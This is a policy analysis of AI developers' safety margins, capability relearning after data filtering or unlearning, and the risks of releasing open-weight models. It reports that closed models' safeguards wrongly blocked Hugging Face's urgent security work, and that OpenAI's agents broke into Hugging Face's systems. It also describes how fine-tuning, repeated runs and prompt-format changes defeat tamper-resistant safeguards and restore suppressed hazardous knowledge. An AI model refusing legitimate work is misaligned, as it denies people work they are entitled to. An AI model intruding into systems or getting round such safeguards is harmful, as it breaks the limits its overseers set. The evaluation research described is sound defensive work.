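Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The three-month interval had also pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In a self-review from October 2024, Anthropic found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026).

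The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. But Davidson and colleagues had estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone was worth a factor of about 9 on several benchmarks. Even if the gain was smaller for newer models, this omission could have used up much of a sixfold buffer before anyone invented a new method.

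The October 2024 revision replaced the number with a judgement. Under version 2.2, which kept this approach, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in methods available to a moderately resourced group. Staff also made informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next full round of tests. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but outsiders had no figure to check its decision against.

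The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess all its publicly deployed models in each Risk Report, not just new ones. This is useful for capabilities that surface late, since a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. However, the policy does not set a minimum amount of new elicitation work for older models, so the value of each reassessment depends on how much Anthropic chooses to do.

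Outsiders cannot calculate OpenAI's margin either, because the company has not published the scores that mark its thresholds. In August 2026, however, it took precautions without first establishing that a model had reached one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, along with a security incident involving Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. Acting when a model may have reached a threshold has much the same effect as a margin. But nobody can rely on OpenAI to do so again unless it says in advance how much evidence is enough.

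### How long a margin has to last

A developer that hosts its own model needs a margin that lasts until it can retest the model and act on the result. If, for illustration, new methods tripled a model's effective compute every year, then after t years it would be 3ᵗ times its level at release. If the model became dangerous at 8 times that level, it would get there when 3ᵗ = 8, after about 23 months.

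If the developer tests every six months, it needs a margin of at least 3^0.5, or about 1.7, at each test. At release, the danger level is 8 times the model's level. That ratio falls to 4.6 after six months, 2.7 after a year and 1.5 after 18 months. The model therefore fails the test at 18 months, which gives the developer about five months to add safeguards or withdraw it. Each test has to use the newest methods, or the developer will overestimate the remaining margin.

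The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after a failed test, so the margin at release would have to last for as long as anyone might use the weights. At the assumed rate, five years would require a margin of 243 and ten years a margin of about 59,000. No developer could justify such margins from the available evidence. The figures mainly show that a fixed margin cannot protect against steady improvement that continues indefinitely.

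How long a hosted model's safety margin must last also depends on security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed some headroom in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it. A thief can keep improving a stolen copy long after the next test, so a margin that covers only the months until then won't be enough unless any theft fails or happens late.

Old open weights add less risk once better models are freely available, but it would be dangerous for every developer to rely on this argument, since each could point to the others to justify its own release. To avoid this race to the bottom, Anthropic's 2023 policy assessed danger as if other companies' language models did not exist. The 2026 version allows Anthropic to take competitors into account, but its board and an independent trust must approve a Risk Report if that comparison plays a major role in a decision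 to proceed.

### Margins that are too wide or too narrow

A wide margin imposes restrictions before they are needed. At the assumed rate of improvement, a twentyfold margin would bring in protections about 2.7 years before the model became dangerous, and a fivefold margin about 1.5 years before. The wider margin means an extra 15 months of restrictions for customers and the developer, but it gives more protection if methods improve faster than expected or if the first test missed something.

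These restrictions can be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to their computing cost. Filters also block some legitimate biology and security work. If a margin is so wide that every new model fails, the test no longer helps the developer decide which models need the most protection.

A developer could weigh the risk of too little protection against the risk of too much by estimating the cost of each. If p is the chance that a model becomes dangerous before the next opportunity to act, H is the expected harm if it does so without extra protection, and K is the cost of that protection, the protection is worthwhile when p × H is greater than K. If H is $1 billion and K is $10 million, the break-even probability is 1%. A hosted model with a 0.5% chance of becoming dangerous in the next six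 months would not need the protection yet. An open-weight model with a 10% chance over the years its weights remain in use would be well above the threshold, although the main protection for that model may be not publishing it at all, which has a very different cost.

Nobody knows p or H well enough to settle a real case this way, but the comparison shows why different measures should have different margins. Extra testing is a small, reversible step, so a developer can start it while a model is still far from the threshold. Withdrawing a product is disruptive, and the developer of a hosted model can wait for stronger evidence before doing so. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use and extend its model, because it can stop a dangerous enhancement when it appears.

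A margin also has to be one that the developer will keep to under commercial pressure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI reviewed the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and judged that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The sixfold buffer supports both points. Anthropic could not reliably measure whether it was keeping to the number, but without a number, outsiders have less information to judge whether a model is far enough from danger.

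## Capabilities that are missing and capabilities that are suppressed

To judge how long a model's hazard score will stay low, a developer needs to know why it is low. The safety margin will last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material than if it already knows the material and new methods can bring it back, because no prompt or training trick can retrieve information that is not in the weights.

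A capability is missing if the model never learned it, perhaps because the developer removed the relevant text before pretraining. It is suppressed if the model learned it but later training hid it. Refusal training is the mildest kind of suppression. Stronger kinds, which researchers call unlearning, make the model give wrong or meaningless answers on a topic even when it doesn't refuse.

### Relearning cost

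Further training can distinguish a suppressed capability from a missing one. For example, two models might each score 26% on a biology test, but one reaches 65% after training on 1 million tokens of biology papers while the other needs 500 million to reach the same score. The first model almost certainly had most of the knowledge already.

The relearning cost is the data and compute that someone would need to restore a capability the developer filtered out or suppressed. For a model with weights θ and a target score s,

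R(θ, s) = the lowest cost at which any method brings the model up to s.

If a team succeeds for $1,000, R is at most $1,000. Failure at that price is weaker evidence that R is higher, because a better method may cost less.

### Removing the text before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to build models that had never learned about topics related to biological weapons. They filtered the training text in two stages. First, a program searched each document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology papers. The program passed the roughly 92% of pretraining documents that contained few or none of these terms. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. This second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

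The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final training phase. They saw no net loss on general tests outside biology, including those of common sense and reading comprehension.

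A model can score 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. To measure what the models knew about the filtered topics, O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. It trains a small add-on to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking worked somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering on the second format, where the filtered models scored no better than chance.

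The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers also trained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with little connection to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could hardly have taught the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights of the models with circuit breaking. This is the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

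Training on 300 million tokens is fairly cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which costs $170 at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to train for 100 steps could probably afford thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure includes writing the test questions, so it probably overstates the cost of gathering papers that are already public. Unpublished protocols could cost much more and may not be for sale.

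The experiment also favoured filtering in some ways. The keywords came from the same collection of papers that the researchers later used to try to restore the knowledge, so the filter suited the test unusually well. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the standard biology questions. A stronger model might have pieced together more from the text left after filtering.

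### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can also give the model the missing information directly. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than alone. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

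The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, which is much easier than planning an experiment from many papers. The researchers add that someone who can search for the right passage can also read it without a model. This is less reassuring if the model can search and compare thousands of papers that the user would never read.

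For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. The company could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and connect the model to a database of it only for vetted customers. An open-weight developer has no such control, since users can connect the model to any documents they have. Relearning published facts may then take little more effort than finding them.

### Filtering at other scales

No published replication of *Deep Ignorance* appears to have used a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The closest evidence from a larger model comes from OpenAI, which halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found little effect. That result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence because much of the data remained. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from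 each example, will need more extensive filtering.

Results from smaller models are more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and passages inside them. A document about another subject can still teach a model a little medicine, much as the early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

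Filtering medical text out of the training data became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with individual medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the matching unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

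Those factors describe how far behind a filtered model is before anyone tries to improve it, but catching up may take very little training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much it takes in a similar medical experiment and tested a way to make relearning harder. After filtering out medical documents, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens of further training on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

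| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The 0.10 million tokens for the largest document-filtered model and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* probably differ so much because they measure different kinds of recovery. 100,000 tokens are roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The model probably caught up mostly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which help it predict the text but don't help it answer many questions. *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions. The amount of training needed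 to relearn a capability can evidently vary enormously with what counts as recovery, so an assessor should choose a target close to the actual hazard.

Suppression during pretraining meant that the largest model needed about twenty times as many tokens to relearn the knowledge, with little damage to general performance. This makes it harder to use the number of tokens needed for relearning to tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. A high number may mean that the model lacks the information, or that the developer has made the model hard to train on that subject. Someone may later find a training method that gets around this resistance, whereas a model that lacks the facts would still need a source for them. Even the highest figure in the table is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens. Glarou and Jaggi did not test models above about 1 billion parameters or genuinely hazardous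 knowledge.

Other ways of countering the unwanted knowledge have failed. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into the last phase of training, expecting it to make the real facts harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions.

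### The record of suppression after pretraining

A small amount of further training has repeatedly restored knowledge and behaviour that developers suppressed after pretraining. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing safeguards consistently fail within several hundred training steps, and often sooner.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that seemed to do much better, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the fine-tuning fails. The paper described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous testing it considered, and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps.

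In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated some of those tests on the published TAR models. They identified several ways an evaluation can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

Chance can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Earlier tests of RepNoise, a safeguard meant to withstand further training, had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated the test five times, some runs overcame the safeguard almost completely. They also repeated three tests of TAR, a safeguard with the same aim. Its developers had reported biology scores of about 25%, 45% and 25% after further training, but the best of five repeats exceeded 60% in each test, close to the score of the original, unprotected model. The best run matters because an adversary can keep it and discard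 the others. If 30% of runs succeed, a single test will miss the problem 70% of the time, and five tests will still miss it 17% of the time.

Recovery also became more reliable when a widely used training program replaced the custom code from the original studies, and small changes to the settings had a similar effect. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to training that became unstable in its first steps. The safeguard had made learning harder but left much of the knowledge in place.

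Sometimes the knowledge reappeared without any training. An early TAR model scored about 25% when the evaluators used the standard question format and looked only at which letter the model favoured. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies, it scored above 45%. A later version fixed this but gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored about 5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original model. Because general damage can also lower a hazard score, evaluators cannot tell from that score alone whether a model is safe.

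Skilled evaluators can also get different results when they test the same safeguard. In the tampering study described earlier, Che and colleagues raised a TAR model's biology score only to 36%, while Qi and colleagues got above 60%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but a developer who had seen only the lower figure would have trusted the safeguard too much.

Larger comparisons since then have reached broadly similar conclusions. *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and concludes that current safeguards added after pretraining are largely unsuccessful under systematic testing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports that simple methods involving no further training made models with TAR or a newer defence answer between 16% and 96% of harmful requests, up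 from below 10% in most cases. The paper tested whether the models refused, so the results provide little evidence about whether unlearned knowledge comes back.

### Facts and general skills

Filtering training data works best when a capability depends on specific facts that appear in relatively few documents. Suppose a laboratory procedure has six settings, each with ten plausible values. If the right values were missing from the model's training data, there would be a million combinations to try, far too many for a laboratory, so someone would have to supply the values.

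Finding flaws in software, by contrast, relies on reading code, working out what a program does with unexpected input and reasoning about the consequences. Even if a developer removed every hacking tutorial from the training data, the model would still learn these skills from ordinary programming text. Removing the programming text as well would ruin the model for most customers. Much of the text left after removing the tutorials is also useful to both attackers and defenders, since a description of how to fix a flaw usually explains the flaw. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive security as an open question for filtering.

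The missing practice is also easier to replace in cybersecurity, because a program can check whether an attempt worked. RL can then build the skill from the model's own successful attempts, without any of the filtered text. A filtered model might therefore score poorly on a hacking test at release and improve quickly afterwards.

Filtering has been less successful against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. In some experiments by other researchers, models trained on less toxic text were easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can behave badly without any precise knowledge, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it.

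Even a filter that targets facts may have to be broad. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing text on a whole scientific field from the training data can produce a durable safeguard, but removing text on a niche topic does not. They also cite evidence that models can infer facts that no single training document states. If a filter removes only the most dangerous papers, a model could still work out some of their contents from the surrounding literature.

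### What a risk assessor can infer

Suppose an open-weight model scores 27% on a biology hazard test, and its developer wants to claim that a group with $50,000 could not make it dangerous. The developer's team tries several training methods, repeats each with different random orderings, and gives the model relevant documents in the prompt. If this raises the score to 65% for $500, the developer should treat 65% as the model's real score, whatever caused the original 27%.

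If the team spends $200,000 on data and compute and the score never exceeds 35%, the developer has good evidence for its claim. The evidence is stronger if the developer also filtered the pretraining text, which gives reason to think that the model lacks the information and that a new training method would not release it. The evidence is weaker if the group might have better data than the team, or if someone with more money might restore the capability and publish the result. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the claim always has to specify a budget.

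Safes already carry ratings of this kind. Qi and colleagues give the example of a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows that a burglar with more time or better tools may get in, and can decide whether to add an alarm. A relearning cost with a stated target, method, budget and date would give a risk assessor similar information. An assessor who had only a score of 27%, with no attempt at relearning, could not tell whether the group would need $500 or $500,000 to recover the capability.

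## How release decisions and laws treat later modification

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider more than whether a group could make the model dangerous for $500. The release may add little danger if the group can already download another model that does the same job. Developers and lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible for versions that other people make later.

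### Marginal and absolute risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools make possible. Its absolute risk is the danger from how people could use the model, whatever else is available. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon has a high absolute risk. But if anyone can already download three equally helpful models, its marginal risk is close to zero, so withholding it would protect almost nobody.

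For a fair comparison, a developer has to look at what people could make of each model after release. For an actor a with budget b at date t, the relevant difference is

A₁(a, b, t) − A₀(a, b, t),

where A₁ is the highest score the actor could get from the new model and A₀ is the highest score they could get from any model already public. Suppose the best public model scores 30% on a hazard test as shipped and 50% after a $10,000 training run. The new model scores 33% as shipped and 62% after the same run. The shipped versions differ by 3 points, but the release adds 12 points to what a team with $10,000 can do. The error can also run the other way, as it probably did when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open rivals.

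Tse and colleagues would also compare an open model with closed ones. If a closed model has the same skill, that is a weaker reason to publish the open one, because the closed model's owner still controls access to it.

A gradual rise in capability can go unnoticed even when each marginal comparison is accurate. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test, and a team with $50,000 can get the best open model to score 42%. Five companies then publish models in turn, each 4 points better than the last, so the team can reach 46%, 50%, 54%, 58% and then 62%. Each company can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than one already public. If the test has 100 questions and a margin of error of about 10 points, a company might not even detect the 4-point difference.

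A fixed baseline would catch this. If every company compared its model with what was public at the start of the year and allowed a total rise of up to 10 points, the third release would fail because it is 12 points above the baseline. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change, but they do not propose a fixed baseline or a limit on the total.

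The marginal argument also applies to benefits. If a release adds little risk because similar weights are already public, it probably adds little benefit for researchers and defenders too. A developer that counts only the added risk but all the benefits of open models will nearly always conclude that it should publish.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model carries the highest marginal risk when it is ahead of all other open models, so the gap between the best open and closed models matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

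Two government bodies have made similar comparisons for cybersecurity, using Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with closed models released four months earlier on cyber skills and six months earlier overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has an October 2026 estimate for Z.AI's next model.

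| Estimate | Open models | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

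The true gap could be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Consistent with this, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, the closed model it had matched on cyber tasks, on CAISI's own software problems, which could not have leaked into the training data. The newsletter Interconnects AI adds that standard tests use simple set-ups without the coding software that developers train their models to work in, which could hide skill in both open and closed models.

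Comparisons by release date also leave out price. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open model didn't get as far in each attempt, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

All these estimates compare models as their developers released them, so they leave out latent skill. AISI did no special elicitation and says that its set-up probably slightly underestimates what the open models can do. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about four weeks after AISI published its results. Z.AI writes in *GLM-5.3*, the model's description on Hugging Face, that the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can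 turn known software flaws into working attacks, and from 77.2% to 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws.

These are Z.AI's own figures. Anthropic, a competitor, later tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In April, AISI had called Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen. In July, it had warned that its lag estimates did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview.

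GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a base model can support far more hazardous skill than the first version built on it shows. It is weaker evidence that surfacing the skill takes little effort. Z.AI used a larger and more varied set of training environments than for GLM-5.2, had agents build some of them, and has not disclosed the training data. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company also deliberately trained the model to find flaws, although its skill at building attacks grew more than intended. The training may have taught the model some of that skill rather than surfacing it.

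The example also shows that marginal risk depends on the actor. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so a team with Z.AI's environments, staff and chips might have built something similar without GLM-5.3, and publishing it gave such a team little. For people who can only download a finished model, the best available ExploitBench score rose by about 22 points in Z.AI's tests. The previous best was 32.2%, from Kimi K3, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

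Closed models have latent skills too, but outsiders usually cannot train these models freely. What outsiders can get from open and closed models may therefore differ less than the models' test scores do.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues try to build later modification into the decision to release. They ask developers to set risk thresholds by considering four dimensions together:

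| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, without monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every type of actor gets access at once, and modified versions spread |
| Enabling capability | Which skills make the harm possible | The relevant level is what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning |
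| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders get the model too, but may adapt more slowly than attackers |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable if every DNA supplier screens its orders but unacceptable if few do. This threshold is hard to apply to open weights because they reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

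The standard for enabling capability is demanding. The framework's most capable actor has expertise, private data and computing resources comparable to those of a developer's own team. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Such testing directly addresses the fourth premise of the argument from latent capability.

They also recommend a lower capability threshold for open models than for hosted ones, to be applied to the model as released. Suppose a hosted model needs stronger protection at a score of 60%, and fine-tuning could add 20 points to an open model's score. The open model should then need that protection at a released score of 40%. If its developer measures 55% after fine-tuning, comparing that result with 40% would count the 20 points twice. A threshold somewhat below 60% might still be sensible for the fine-tuned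 score, because nobody can monitor the open model. The framework gives no numbers and leaves the decision to overall judgement, so two developers could apply it to the same model and disagree.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model while evaluating the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures outside the model remain, such as better defences and action by hosting sites.

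Developers should test again after a material change to the training data, post-training method, architecture, tools or form of release. This rule would have required a new test for GLM-5.3, since its post-training changed. But the list covers only changes the developer makes, so it doesn't require a retest when outsiders discover a better way to train an old model. The periodic review of thresholds might catch such a discovery, but only if someone measures how much the new method improves the old weights.

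How much testing a model gets also depends on how it compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of the closed frontier get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, and those well below it get simplified tests. This saves work on weak models, but it could fail when the frontier itself is dangerous. OpenAI's Astra is already at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a model can be well behind the frontier and still do serious harm.

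### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then came broader access and an API, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the company is partly describing its own conduct.

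Its public statement at the launch was largely consistent with this. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.AI would first give access to selected launch partners, expand it later, and release the model publicly in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on its safeguards. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the framework's other co-author, told the newspaper that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

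The order of access is less clear. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that GLM-5.3 was already available through Z.AI's subscription service for programmers, and the DeepLearning.AI article lists plans starting at $18 a month. Paying customers could therefore use some form of the model before the two weeks were over. The vetted partners may have had access to cyber functions that Z.AI blocked for subscribers, which would reconcile the accounts. In that case, Z.AI would have staged access only to those functions and the weights.

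Verified access can also last only as long as Z.AI controls the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI acknowledges it cannot control how people use or modify the published weights. Kumari reports that Anthropic later weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary performance.

Two weeks can give partners time to find and fix flaws in important software, and Z.AI says its models have found more than 2,400. But it adds only about a tenth to the lag of 4 to 7 months that defenders have to prepare. In the framework's terms, Z.AI treated the model as yellow and then as green. That change would be justified only if tests had shown that modified versions posed an acceptable risk. The model's description gives scores for the model as shipped and does not mention the staged release or any worst-case fine-tuning.

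GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions of the model but only three fine-tuned ones, at a time when it showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. There may be so few fine-tuned versions because the model has 753 billion parameters and is expensive to train. But if one person published a good modification, everyone else could download it instead of training their own.

### European rules and the person who modifies a model

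The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

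Developers who sign the Code agree to use methods such as fine-tuning to elicit the capabilities of models with systemic risk at least as well as expected misusers could. They also agree to keep a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, two of the main reasons a pre-release score can be too low. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

Developers still need to test a model before publishing its weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

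Separate European Commission guidelines, also from July 2025, cover people who modify someone else's model. A modifier becomes a provider, with duties of their own, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the guidelines treat a modification as significant if it took more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

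That is far more than it usually takes to bring out a skill. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, so the one-third threshold for that model is 700,000. A team that trains an add-on for a week on eight chips uses 1,344 H100-hours, or about 0.2% of the threshold. Renting 700,000 H100-hours would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million at 2026 prices. For a model that cost $200 million to pretrain, a third is about $67 million, while the long RL run on Kimi K2.6 priced earlier would cost about $103,000.

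Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safeguards, need almost no compute. He is right about the size of the gap. Closing it would not stop criminals, who would not register as providers anyway, so it matters more for legitimate companies and hobbyists who publish modified versions. For example, a biology start-up could spend $100,000 improving a model's laboratory skills and share the weights without becoming a provider under the compute test.

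The high compute threshold protects people who adapt models for harmless purposes. Thousands of small teams fine-tune models for local languages or particular industries, and few could afford to meet a provider's duties. Lowering the threshold from a third to 0.1% would impose those duties on many of them, and could still exempt someone who removes a model's refusals with a few training examples. A rule based on the purpose of the training would be better targeted. For example, anyone who publishes a model after training it for offensive security work could be required to repeat the hazard tests, however little compute they used.

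Until modifiers have such duties, the original developer's tests have to cover foreseeable modifications. For open models, the Code's requirements on elicitation and safety margins therefore matter more than the rule about who becomes a provider.

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses a compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning and RL. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by treating part of its training as a separate modification. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly everyone who adapts a downloaded model.

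### The dispute over openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged real risks but argued that open models help defenders match attackers and let more people find and fix flaws, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

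The best example in favor of public weights comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. Refusals can therefore obstruct legitimate security work when it is urgent, but public weights are not the only possible solution. The owner of a closed model could give verified defenders a version that does not refuse, although a small company under attack may not get the owner's approval in time.

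Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and try to remove its safeguards. Much of the evidence about latent skills and weak safeguards comes from people who could train open models without asking permission. Controlled access can give researchers some of these benefits, but the developer then decides who can check its claims.

Gomes emphasises access for poorer countries. He cites research that found only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the chips needed for AI. A government elsewhere can download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and keep its data in the country. This is a strong argument for small open models. It applies less to a model with 753 billion parameters, which ordinary servers cannot run and which is more likely to have dangerous skills.

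He also argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised alternatives, pointing to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls. The comparison with weights is loose, because smugglers can divert chips that a company sells but nobody can download weights that a developer has never published. Restrictions in one country would still do little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models.

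Critics of open release, and AISI in its comparison, stress that the developer cannot regain control of a model after releasing it. This is especially serious for latent skills, because the developer may discover them only later.

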